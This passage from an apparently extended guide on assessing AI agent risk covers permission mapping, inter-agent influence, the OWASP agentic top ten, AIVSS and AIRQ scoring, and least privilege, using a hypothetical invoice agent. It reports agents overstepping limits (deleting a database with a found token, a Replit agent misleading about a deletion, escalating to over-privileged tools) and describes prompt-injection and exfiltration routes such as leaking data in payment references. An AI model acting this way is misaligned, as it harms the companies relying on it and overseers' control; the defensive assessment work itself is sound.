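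The assessor should also record in the map whether each effect can be undone when the agent causes it by the route it uses. PocketOS could have undone a deletion made through its hosting provider's dashboard, but not one made through the API, which the agent used. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with five other national cyber agencies, advises companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood can wait until the company estimates the risk.

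### Permissions granted, effective and used

An assessor who asks for an agent's permissions could receive any of three lists. Granted permissions are the ones someone assigned directly to the agent's identity. Effective permissions are everything that identity can do, including through inherited roles. Used permissions are the ones that appear in its activity records.

Inheritance explains much of the difference between granted and effective permissions. In Google's cloud, an administrator can assign a role for the whole organisation, a folder, a project or sometimes a single resource, and each level inherits the roles assigned above it. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* defines the effective policy on a resource as the union of its own policy and the policies it inherits. Someone who may administer virtual machines across a project can therefore administer every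 machine in it, even if a machine's own policy gives them a narrower role or none. An assessor who reads only a resource's own settings will miss inherited permissions, and may need extra permissions to see them because Google restricts who can view the policies at higher levels.

An agent can also gain permissions through other identities. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes chains of service accounts, identities created for software rather than people. A service account in one project may have permission to impersonate an account in a second project, which may be able to impersonate one in a third. An agent that holds the first account could gain permissions from each account in the chain.

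Google's tool reports these links but rates them all low in severity. That may be reasonable for conventional software, which follows such a chain only if someone programs it to or breaks in. An agent that meets an obstacle might try the chain on its own initiative, as PocketOS's agent did when it tried a token it had found in an unrelated file.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites two findings of excess permissions, neither specific to agents. In one vendor's analysis of several clouds, identities used only 1% of their permissions. In the other, 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

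Records of use help a company decide which permissions it could remove, but they are a poor guide to what an agent might do. Google's tool covers at most the last 90 days, so a permission that the agent needs only at the end of the financial year will look unused for much of the year. The records can also overstate use, because Google counts permissions as used even if a program only checks whether it has them.

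Unused permissions are also riskier when an agent holds them, because it chooses its own tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The assessor should therefore judge potential harm by the agent's effective permissions and record actual use separately.

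### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent's effective permissions depend on the identity it presents. Clinton describes a spectrum. At one end, the agent uses a service account, a single-purpose identity that has few privileges and is not tied to a person. Anthropic's incident-response agent works this way. At the other end, the agent uses an employee's own credentials, for instance in a chat window or a desktop assistant, and the employee using it is accountable for what it does.

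Clinton is most concerned about the cases in between, where an agent acts under an employee's name in systems the employee is not monitoring. If the agent makes a damaging change there, the log may show the name of an employee who knows nothing about it.

A service account is easier to map than employees' credentials because its permissions form a single list. An agent that uses employees' credentials can reach different things for each employee, and its reach grows whenever one of them gains access to something new. If the finance director and a trainee use the same assistant with the same settings, the company still needs to map what it can reach for each of them. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted each agent's record to include evidence that it does not inherit a human user's broad entitlements.

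Service accounts have a different weakness, in that anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to use the account's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. If it had been using the insider's credentials, the deletion would presumably have failed. The map of an agent with a service account should therefore list everyone who can give it tasks.

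OpenAI recommends combining the two approaches. The agent has its own identity, and each task carries a token tied to the person or system that started it. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials with a narrower scope. This should give clearer records than either end of Clinton's spectrum, but the assessor must find out what the receiving system checks. If it checks only the agent's identity, the user's name helps an investigator afterwards but does not limit what the agent can do.

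### The invoice agent's permissions

Suppose a company has an invoice agent that reads supplier email and the ledger, drafts and sends email, and proposes payments. The head of accounts payable owns the agent, which is meant to match supplier invoices to purchase orders, settle queries with suppliers and propose payments.

The agent has its own service account. To save time during setup, an administrator added that account to the finance team's group, which has access to every finance mailbox and the whole ledger. A clerk must approve each payment before it goes to the bank. The agent has no browser or command line and keeps no notes between sessions.

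| Operation | Granted | Effective | Used in the past 90 days | Where the effect lands | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Invoices mailbox | All four finance mailboxes | Invoices mailbox | The agent's context window | Nothing to undo unless the agent passes the text on |
| Read ledger | Supplier accounts | Whole ledger, including payroll | Supplier accounts | The agent's context window | Nothing to undo unless the agent passes the data on |
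| Draft email | Invoices mailbox | All four finance mailboxes | Invoices mailbox | Drafts folder | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Send email | Invoices mailbox, to any address | All four finance mailboxes, to any address | Invoices mailbox, to existing suppliers | Any mailbox, inside or outside the company | No |
| Propose payment | Payment queue, for any payee | Same as granted | Existing suppliers | The queue the clerk reviews | Yes, until the clerk approves it; afterwards only if the bank can recover the money |

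The inputs apply to every row, because anything the agent reads can influence everything it does next. Anyone can write to the invoices mailbox, staff write the ledger descriptions, and the companies that supply the agent's connectors write the tool descriptions. The agent's inherited membership of the finance group also gives it access to the other three mailboxes, so the people who write to those can influence it too.

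An administrator who checked only the agent's direct grants would see that it could read one mailbox and part of the ledger. Payroll would not appear in those grants or in the record of what the agent had used.

### Three measures of reach

OpenAI uses three terms to compare deployments. One is the reachable surface, which is all the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can get to. For the invoice agent, this means the four mailboxes, the whole ledger, the payment queue and every email address. The definition ignores safeguards, so the clerk's approval does not shrink the reachable surface.

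The effective blast radius is the harm still possible once enforced safeguards are counted. How much the clerk reduces the harm from wrong payments depends on how many the clerk catches. Nothing reduces the harm from leaked payroll data. An enforced safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent instructed to write only to suppliers may still write to someone else. But if the mail server rejects all other recipients, the company can count that rule as a safeguard once it has tested it.

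The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before an independent decision is required. The invoice agent can send email without approval, so the worst thing it can complete is emailing the payroll records to a stranger. It can't complete a fraudulent payment, because it can only propose payments and a clerk has to approve them. A company that concentrated on the payment tool because it handles money would miss the more urgent problem of unapproved email.

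Both the blast radius and the completed effect are useful here. If the clerk approves a wrong payment by mistake, the company loses the money even though the agent didn't complete the payment alone. That loss belongs in the effective blast radius, and someone has to estimate it later.

Requiring approval for outgoing email would help with the payroll problem but might not solve it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply limits that action, but the agent has still read the sensitive record and may be able to disclose it through another permitted path. The invoice agent might be able to disclose data in the payment reference, a short line of text that the payee can read on a bank statement. A clerk checking the payee and the amount could easily overlook this text.

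Clinton's quicker calculation multiplies scope by severity. Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly to a true incident. This is enough to rank the invoice agent as riskier than one that books lunches, but it doesn't show which permission creates the risk.

### When one agent works through another

An accurate map of one agent can still understate what that agent can cause. For example, after a model upgrade in November 2025, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked a second agent for a code fix. When Clinton and colleagues assessed the incident-response agent, the worst outcome they could construct was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in an already restricted incident channel.

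The list of permissions was correct. The agent could post messages but not edit code. But it could message an internal coding agent in Slack, which gave it an indirect route to changing code. The upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 changed no permissions, so the route was presumably already open and the older model had not used it. An assessor could have found this route beforehand by checking who reads each message the agent can send and what those readers can do.

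The incident showed that an agent could reach considerably more than was previously known, but it hardly changed the largest effect the agent could complete, because the coding agent could only submit a change for review. Anthropic evidently found this arrangement acceptable, since requests from one agent to another are now a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring them.

Agents can also gradually come to depend on one another. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only when it deploys it. Over time, other agents start to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, acquires the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions appear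 under a trusted agent's identity. A review of permissions would not find the other agents' trust, because nobody granted it as a permission.

### Parisel's influence graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a systematic way to find such connections. The method represents each agent as a point in a graph and links two agents if they can meet and the link has a wide enough span.

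One agent can influence another in two ways. It may write to a resource that the other reads, such as a queue or a shared folder, so influence runs from the writer to the reader. Or the two may be able to communicate directly, in which case Parisel assumes that influence runs both ways, because even the reply to a simple request can carry an injected instruction.

To measure span, Parisel arranges the company's systems as a tree. The whole company is the root, at depth 0, with divisions or departments below it and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources is:

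distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the two resources' lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit of the company that contains both. F is a multiplier from 1.00 to 2.00, taken from the more sensitive of the two. F depends on whether confidentiality, integrity or both are at stake, and on whether the resource involves direct access or authority to approve someone else's access. A resource also inherits the sensitivity of the units above it.

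In a company whose departments sit directly below the root, two resources in different departments share only the root, so D is 0 and the distance before the multiplier is 2^−1, or 0.5. If either resource has the highest multiplier, 2, the distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, the maximum possible. Two resources in the same department share that department, so D is 1 and the distance before the multiplier is 2^−3, or 0.125. Parisel gives a multiplier of 1.35 to approval points that are sensitive for either confidentiality or integrity, which makes the distance 1.35 × 0.125, or about 0.17.

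Each additional level of depth divides the distance by four, while F can at most double it, so sensitivity can reorder distances within a level but cannot outweigh a whole level of the tree.

Two agents are linked if the span between them reaches a threshold the company chooses. If the agents interact through a shared resource, the span is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they communicate directly, it is the greatest distance between anything one can act on and anything the other can act on.

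Parisel then adds to each agent's reach the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of links. This is deliberately a worst case, since influencing another agent is not the same as controlling it. The company can use the result to check whether it has authorised every link, whether any agent's total reach is too wide, and whether any agent can influence the one that approves or denies its requests.

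Parisel's worked example includes a pair of agents with that last problem. The first agent is trying to get a release approved and writes evidence to a queue. The second reads the evidence and decides whether to allow the release. Each agent stays within its individual limit, so a review of either one alone might find nothing wrong, but the first can influence the second's decision in its own favour.

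The invoice agent would be in the same position if the company replaced the clerk with an approval agent that read the payment queue. But Parisel's method might miss this. Suppose both agents work only with resources in the finance department, none with a multiplier above 1.35. Their span is then at most 0.17, below the threshold of 0.21875 in Parisel's example. The graph would show no link between them, so the check for manipulated decisions would skip them, because it covers only linked agents. If one of the resources had the highest multiplier, the span could reach 0.25, which is enough for the link to appear.

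The result would therefore depend on a sensitivity label that someone chose by judgement, even though a manipulated payment costs the same whatever the label. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then have more links to review.

This is a screening model by a single author, demonstrated only on an example with ten invented agents. Those agents interact only through shared resources, so the example does not test the rule for direct communication, which applies to Anthropic's case. Parisel acknowledges that distance ignores the type of operation, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero. The model also leaves out timing and financial loss. A span of 1.0 means that two agents connect distant and sensitive parts of a company, but not that they are about six times as dangerous as a pair with a span of 0.17.

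For a company with 100 agents, each with 20 permissions, the calculation would need at most about four million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Most of the effort goes into drawing the tree, labelling the resources and finding out which agents can communicate.

A company can get much of the benefit without the formula by recording in each agent's inventory which other agents read what it writes and which ones it can message. For the invoice agent, the company should also look outside its own systems, because some suppliers may have agents reading the email it sends them.

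## Naming and ranking the risks

The map of the invoice agent shows that it can read payroll records and send email to any address. The map does not show what could lead the agent to combine those permissions, who would suffer, or whether that matters more than a wrong payment. The assessor next describes specific events that could cause harm and decides which to deal with first.

### Using a list to find forgotten risks

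A risk taxonomy is a categorised list of the ways a kind of system can fail. Its main use is to help assessors find scenarios they would otherwise overlook. Someone asked to name the invoice agent's risks will probably think of a fake invoice, because it is a familiar fraud. They may not think of a connector that changes after installation, or of a clerk who approves a payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. An assessor working through the list has to describe how each failure could happen or write down why it can't.

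OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), hundreds of people contributed, and most entries have a real incident behind them. The examples below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by one of the project's leaders.

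| Entry | What happens | Example | Does it take an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions replace the agent's task | A user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and text in the thread makes it send the conversation and attachments to an outsider | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Told to "clean old items", an agent deletes valid records | No |
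| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses authority it should not have | A powerful GitHub token leaks to a lesser agent, which makes a private repository public | No |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent brings in harmful behaviour | A tool's output suggests further actions, and the agent takes them with its own credentials | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | A web page tells Auto-GPT to download a script, which breaks out of its container | Yes |
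| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information influences later tasks | Text planted in Gemini's memory causes wrong answers weeks later | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives other agents' instructions and alters them | Yes |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A false alarm from one security agent leads others to shut down a network | No |
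| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the agent's word | A copilot reports that a supplier payment meets policy, and a finance operator approves a fraud | Yes |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose | A Replit agent deletes a production database and gives misleading answers about it | No |

Some entries will not apply. The invoice agent has no command line, so it has no obvious way to run harmful code. It keeps no notes between sessions, so false information in an email should not outlast the session in which the agent reads it. The assessor should record these reasons along with the conclusion, because an upgrade that adds memory would make the second reason false.

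The entries also overlap. In the fraudulent payment example, the copilot's false assurance came from poisoned memory, so it belongs under ASI06 as well as ASI09. The PocketOS deletion fits ASI03, because the agent used a token from an unrelated file, and arguably ASI10 too. Assessors don't need to settle on one category, because the list is meant to help them think of scenarios. The number of entries that apply to an agent is therefore a poor measure of its risk.

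### Where the lists are thin

Six of the ten definitions depend on an attacker, while the other four cover a good deal of accidental harm. *OWASP ASI02*, from the security vendor Galileo, includes ambiguous instructions among the causes of tool misuse. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* notes that an agent with excessive access can exceed its role even when nobody has compromised a system.

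Plain error gets less attention. When the invoice agent misreads a credit note as a bill, it uses the right tool, with the right permission, for the right purpose. An assessor could file that under tool misuse, but is unlikely to think of it from the name. ASI08 does not help much either, because it concerns how faults spread and grow rather than where they begin, according to an OWASP passage that Adversa AI quotes.

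A separate OWASP list, for applications built on language models generally, partly fills this gap. Its August 2026 edition includes misinformation, meaning false output credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation ranks seventh on the list but is among the top risks by number of incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, although it would not make the top ten by incident count alone.

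According to OWASP, few successful injection attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. This is plausible, but the databases can't confirm it because they don't record failed attacks. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Expert opinion and incident records agree better about this risk than about injection, and Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that this is where they agree most clearly. An assessor should use both lists, but should not judge how often something happens by the order of the entries.

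MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a much more detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It records tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve), techniques (how they do it) and mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a round of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

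That detail is useful for the invoice agent. Zenity, which contributed techniques for attacking agents, describes one in which the attacker gets an agent to put sensitive data into the input of a tool that writes something, so the data leaves through an apparently legitimate action. An assessor who knew this technique might consider whether the invoice agent could leak payroll data in a payment reference. Zenity Labs describe a case study even closer to the invoice agent's work, in which a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a vendor's bank details and an attacker with no access to any company account gets Copilot to return fraudulent ones.

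But ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. MITRE defines its execution tactic, for example, by what "the adversary is trying" to run. The PocketOS deletion involved no adversary, so it has no natural place in ATLAS. Finance teams may also need MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, which covers fraudsters' behaviour.

OpenAI gives a shorter list of eight classes to test:

- prompt injection
- tool misuse and excessive agency
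- identity and delegation abuse
- supply-chain compromise
- context and memory poisoning
- sensitive-data disclosure
- runaway or cascading execution
- control and audit tampering.

Each class in OpenAI's list comes with something to validate, which makes tests easier to write from it than from OWASP's list. For runaway execution, for example, the company should confirm that it can enforce limits on how much the agent does and delegates. Sensitive-data disclosure is a helpful category because it is defined by its effect, so it covers accidental leaks as well as theft. Control and audit tampering has its own class, whereas Sotiropoulos mentions evading monitoring only under rogue agents. OpenAI also comes closest to naming a business consequence, with approved capabilities that combine into "an unintended business effect". But its list has no class for a person misled into approving something,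 which is the most likely way for the invoice agent to lose money.

Governments have published less material that an assessor could use as a checklist of agent failures. OpenAI's guide refers readers to NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and to an analysis by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation of public responses on agent security. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is organised by type of safeguard, such as access control or audit. It can help an assessor notice a missing safeguard, but the assessor still has to work out what could go wrong without it. The agentic AI guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more directly useful because it contains worked scenarios and a scheme for classifying an agent's actions that applies with or without an attacker.

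The people who run the process know about risks that an assessor would not find from any of these lists, such as a supplier stopping deliveries over an unpaid bill or a price rise that nobody authorised. For the invoice agent, the assessor could ask the head of accounts payable which mistakes the clerks made last year, which of them cost the most to put right, and which emails a new clerk may not send without asking.

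### Turning an entry into a scenario

"Agent Goal Hijack" is too vague to test. To make it specific, the assessor fills in five things:

1. The cause, including who or what starts the event.
2. The permission the agent uses, taken from the map.
3. The effect, as something an observer could check.
4. The affected party, who may not be the company.
5. The existing safeguard, meaning one already in operation and not one the company plans to add.

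An assessor can often decide whether to keep a scenario by looking for the permission that would produce its effect. If no such permission is on the map, either the scenario is impossible or the map is incomplete, and it is worth finding out which.

Here are three scenarios for the invoice agent.

| | Payroll leak | Redirected payment | Unapproved price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A stranger emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to send payroll records to an outside address | A thief posing as a supplier emails new bank details and says the finance team has already verified them | A supplier asks in good faith whether the company accepts a 6% price rise |
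| Permission used | Read the whole ledger; send email to any address | Propose payment to any payee | Send email from the invoices mailbox |
| Effect | The records reach the stranger's mailbox | The agent proposes the payment with a note that the details are verified, and the clerk approves it | The agent accepts in order to settle the query, and the supplier starts charging the new price |
| Affected party | The employees, and the company as their employer | The company, which loses the money, and the real supplier, who is still unpaid | The company, which must pay more or dispute the agreement |
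| Existing safeguard | None enforced | The clerk, who catches an unknown share of wrong payments | None enforced |

The first scenario comes from ASI01 and the second from ASI09, supplemented by the ATLAS case study. The third involves no attacker or malfunction. OpenAI's class of tool misuse and excessive agency covers it, but an assessor is more likely to think of it by talking to someone in purchasing than by reading about that class.

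A company can test all three risks with invented data. For the payroll leak, a tester adds a fictional employee to a copy of the ledger, emails the hidden instruction, and checks whether the employee's record arrives in an outside mailbox the tester controls. For the redirected payment, the tester switches off the bank connection, puts false proposals into a clerk's normal queue, and counts how many the clerk approves. For the price rise, the tester sends the question in several wordings and reads the replies.

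An assessor should split a scenario when its variants call for different safeguards. For example, an agent could leak payroll data by email or in a payment reference. A rule that limits email to known suppliers would stop most of the email leaks but wouldn't affect payment references. If the assessor records both as one risk, the company may add the email rule and mark the whole risk as dealt with.

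### Scoring a flaw: AIVSS

An assessor can rank a few scenarios for one agent by discussion, but companies with hundreds of findings across dozens of agents usually want a numerical score. Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), whose version 0.8 dates from March 2026, adds to the CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

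OWASP justify the addition with an example. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database is dangerous in a simple reporting tool. It is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS calculates the increase, which it calls the uplift, and then adjusts the total for safeguards:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

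AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total score of ten amplification factors. The assessor scores each factor 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full. The last column shows one reasonable set of scores for the invoice agent.

| Factor | Scores 1 if the agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | Commits actions in production without a human co-signing | 1 |
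| External tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Contextual awareness | Bases decisions on broad signals from its environment | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in its output, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
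| Dynamic identity | Takes on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works within a complex system of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changes its own tools or control flow, or runs code it generates | 0 |
| Factor sum | | 4.5 |

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. An assessor who cannot show that the safeguards work must use 1.

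Suppose the agent's email connector has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a published exploit. The uplift is 5 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 2.2, and with no effective safeguards the AIVSS score is 7.2. OWASP's bands are low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above), so the uplift moves the flaw from medium to high.

The result depends on the assessor's judgement. If a second assessor gave contextual awareness 0 instead of 0.5, the score would be 6.9 and the finding would be medium. The rubric can also miss the main problem. Its dynamic identity factor measures whether an identity changes, not how much it can access. The invoice agent uses one fixed service account, so it scores 0 on this factor, even though that account's membership of the finance group exposes the payroll records.

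Strong safeguards would multiply the score of 7.2 by 0.67, reducing it to 4.8. AIVSS allows no larger reduction, because OWASP holds that no safeguard fully removes the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional, and the designers who agreed on it expect to revise it as companies report results. The reduction in the score does not measure the reduction in losses. A clerk who catches nine wrong payments in ten cuts the expected loss by 90%, but the score would still fall by at most 33%.

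OWASP caution that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring how far apart they are. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same difference in harm or financial loss as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tell assessors not to average scores and to give findings in the same band, such as a 9.4 and a 9.7, equal priority. They do want assessors to act on a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2. Because a small change in score can cross a boundary, a finding close to one deserves a second opinion before assessors act on it.

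The parts of the calculation may be more useful than the total. If a flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS, most of the risk comes from the agent's capabilities. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, since a patch alone would make little difference.

An AIVSS score also has to start from a flaw. The unapproved price rise involves no flaw, because the agent, the connector and the mail server all worked as designed. A company that ranked its risks only by AIVSS would leave that scenario out.

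### Scoring a product: AIRQ

AIRQ is the method that Neelou and colleagues used to score 100 agents. It rates whole products in their default configuration, on three scales that Adversa AI define:

- A, attack surface (1 to 10): how easily someone can compromise the agent
- B, blast radius (1 to 10): how much damage a compromised agent can do
- D, defence controls (0 to 15): how strong its safeguards are.

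The overall score combines them:

AIRQ score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The 7 is Adversa's threshold for adequate defences, and the 5 is its threshold for a meaningful attack surface. If D is exactly 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals B. Weaker defences make the fraction smaller, and a large attack surface then reduces it further.

Two hypothetical agents have equally poor defences (D = 3). The first has a wide attack surface (A = 6) and can do great damage (B = 8), so it scores 8 × (18/7 + 5) / 11, or 5.5. The second is a narrow tool (A = 2) that can do little harm (B = 2), so it scores 2 × (6/7 + 5) / 7, or 1.7. Under AIRQ's recommended bands, the first agent is "low risk" and the second is "critical risk".

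These labels are the wrong way round as descriptions of residual risk. AIRQ's bands for the separate scales put the first agent's attack surface and defences at high risk and its blast radius at critical. Adversa describes the second agent's category as the "lowest risk posture by construction".

This is because Adversa designed the score to show how much capability an agent's defences support. It deliberately marks down agents with little capability, even well-defended ones. B multiplies everything else, so an agent that can do more damage gets a higher score. Adversa calls the result the "AI Risk Appetite" that an agent supports, an unusual use of the term, since a risk appetite normally belongs to an organisation. The score might help a buyer looking for a powerful product with defences to match.

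The score can mislead a company trying to reduce its risk. If the company cut the first agent's permissions until B fell from 8 to 4, with A and D unchanged, the score would drop from 5.5 to 2.8 and the label would change from low risk to critical. The company should use the three scales separately and ignore the combined score.

The separate scales have limits of their own. A published attack on a product raises its attack-surface score, while a product that researchers have ignored keeps its base score, so obscure products can look safer than well-studied ones. An automated pipeline of AI models produces the scores, with human review of anything it flags. Adversa acknowledge that the weights reflect editorial judgement and that two raters could give the same agent different scores. (How far the evidence supports each defence score is a matter for the audit.)

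Adversa also sort products into four quadrants, divided at A = 5 and D = 7. Any agent with the lethal trifecta gets an attack-surface score (A) of at least 4.8, and Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98 of their 100 agents. They put 49% of the agents in the two quadrants where A is below 5. If they applied the minimum as written, at least 47 of the 100 agents must have scores between 4.8 and 5. Adversa ask for a written review of any agent within 0.3 of a boundary, which would include all of these. For nearly half of the products, then, a score below 5 is very weak evidence that they are less exposed than products just above it.

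Overlap between the scales also affects the finding that tool execution explains 76% of the variance in blast radius. Help Net Security reports that tool execution predicts blast radius better than the type of agent, the vendor's reputation or any single defence. But AIRQ's tool-execution factor covers running code, access to files and exposure of credentials. Blast radius has separate factors for the same three things, which together make up half of its weight. An agent with an unrestricted command line will tend to score high on both scales, whatever has happened in practice.

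Adversa reply that this is not double-counting, because one scale measures how easily an attacker can reach a capability and the other measures how much damage it allows. That is a fair reason to have both scales, but the correlation between them is still not independent evidence, because some of the 76% must come from the inputs they share.

### What a score can and cannot rank

AIVSS can sort technical findings into rough priority groups if the same people score them in the same way. AIRQ's blast-radius scale can help a company decide which of several products to examine first. The company can check either ranking against what it knows about its own systems.

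The sum of the scores is not meaningful, because the scale does not define how much harm a point represents. Two findings of 4.5 do not amount to one of 9.0. Ten minor findings would add up to more than one critical finding, and a team could halve its total by fixing trivial flaws while the critical one stayed open. A sum would also count overlapping findings more than once, since a single weakness in the email connector could appear under goal hijack, tool misuse and data disclosure.

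The scores are not probabilities either. An AIVSS score of 7.2 does not mean a 72% chance of an incident, because the formula doesn't include a time period or a number of opportunities. An agent would get the same score whether it handled fifty invoices a month or fifty thousand. The threat multiplier records only whether an exploit exists and whether anyone is using it, not how likely an incident is. To apply its risk tolerance, a company needs an estimate of frequency and loss, which it can't get by rescaling a severity score.

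The three invoice scenarios can be ranked provisionally without scores. The payroll leak comes first, because the agent can complete it alone and nobody can undo it. The price rise comes second, because the agent can complete that alone too, and the company tolerates no unapproved contracts. The redirected payment comes third for now, because it also requires the clerk to make a mistake. It would move up if a test showed that the clerk catches only two false payments in ten. The first two scenarios both depend on the agent's freedom to email anyone without approval, so the company should try to cut that permission first.

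## Cutting permissions to what the task needs

If the invoice agent can do its job without the freedom to email anyone, the company should remove that freedom. This rule is called least privilege. Companies often break it even with people and ordinary software, and agents make it harder to follow.

### Why agents strain least privilege

A conventional program performs the operations its developers wrote, so an engineer can list them and grant only the permissions they require. The permissions an agent needs depend on its task and on what it discovers along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant that uses its owner's classic GitHub token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the owner can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools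 in that repository. The next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks is too broad for each of them.

The agent also chooses which of its tools to use, and it may choose badly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that six of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. In one, the agent must change an employee's reporting manager. Three ordinary tools do this through the normal HR process, with its validation and audit log. The other three use far more authority, for instance by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

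The rates ranged from 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B to under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents made worse choices after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The test is harsh because every ordinary tool fails at first, but it is lenient in not counting agents that turn to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once, even though a retry would have worked. Newer models may do better.

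Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on every tool. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. In the best result, labels plus an instruction to prefer least privilege raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels therefore lower the likelihood of misuse but not the possible loss, because the agent can still use the powerful tool.

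### Five levels of restriction

The most direct way to cut an agent's permissions is to shorten the list of tools it can see. Clinton advises a company worried about losing its production database to remove the delete operation and keep the rest of the connector. The chance of a deletion through that connector is then close to zero, whatever the agent reads or infers. The software around the model must reject calls to tools that are not on the list, and the connector's credential should not permit deletion either. Hiding a delete tool would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent used a token it had found in a file.

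A tool can also appear only at the step that needs it, which researchers call capability gating. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, record what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. Software then finds the cheapest chain of tools that reaches the goal:

cost of a chain = number of tools + λ × total risk penalty

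The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The company chooses λ. At the default of 2, one high-risk step counts as much as nine read-only steps, so the software will choose a much longer chain to avoid sending or deleting anything. If the chain still needs a risky tool, the software hides that tool from the agent until its use is authorised. For example, an agent that only summarises an email never gets the send tool, and one that must reply gets it only after a trusted source has confirmed the recipient.

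In Iyer and Babu's controlled tests, gating stopped every injected call to a high-risk tool while the gate hid that tool. The protection failed when text in an email could forge the confirmation. Gating makes a harmful call less likely, but it does not prevent misuse after authorisation, such as sending the wrong file to a confirmed recipient.

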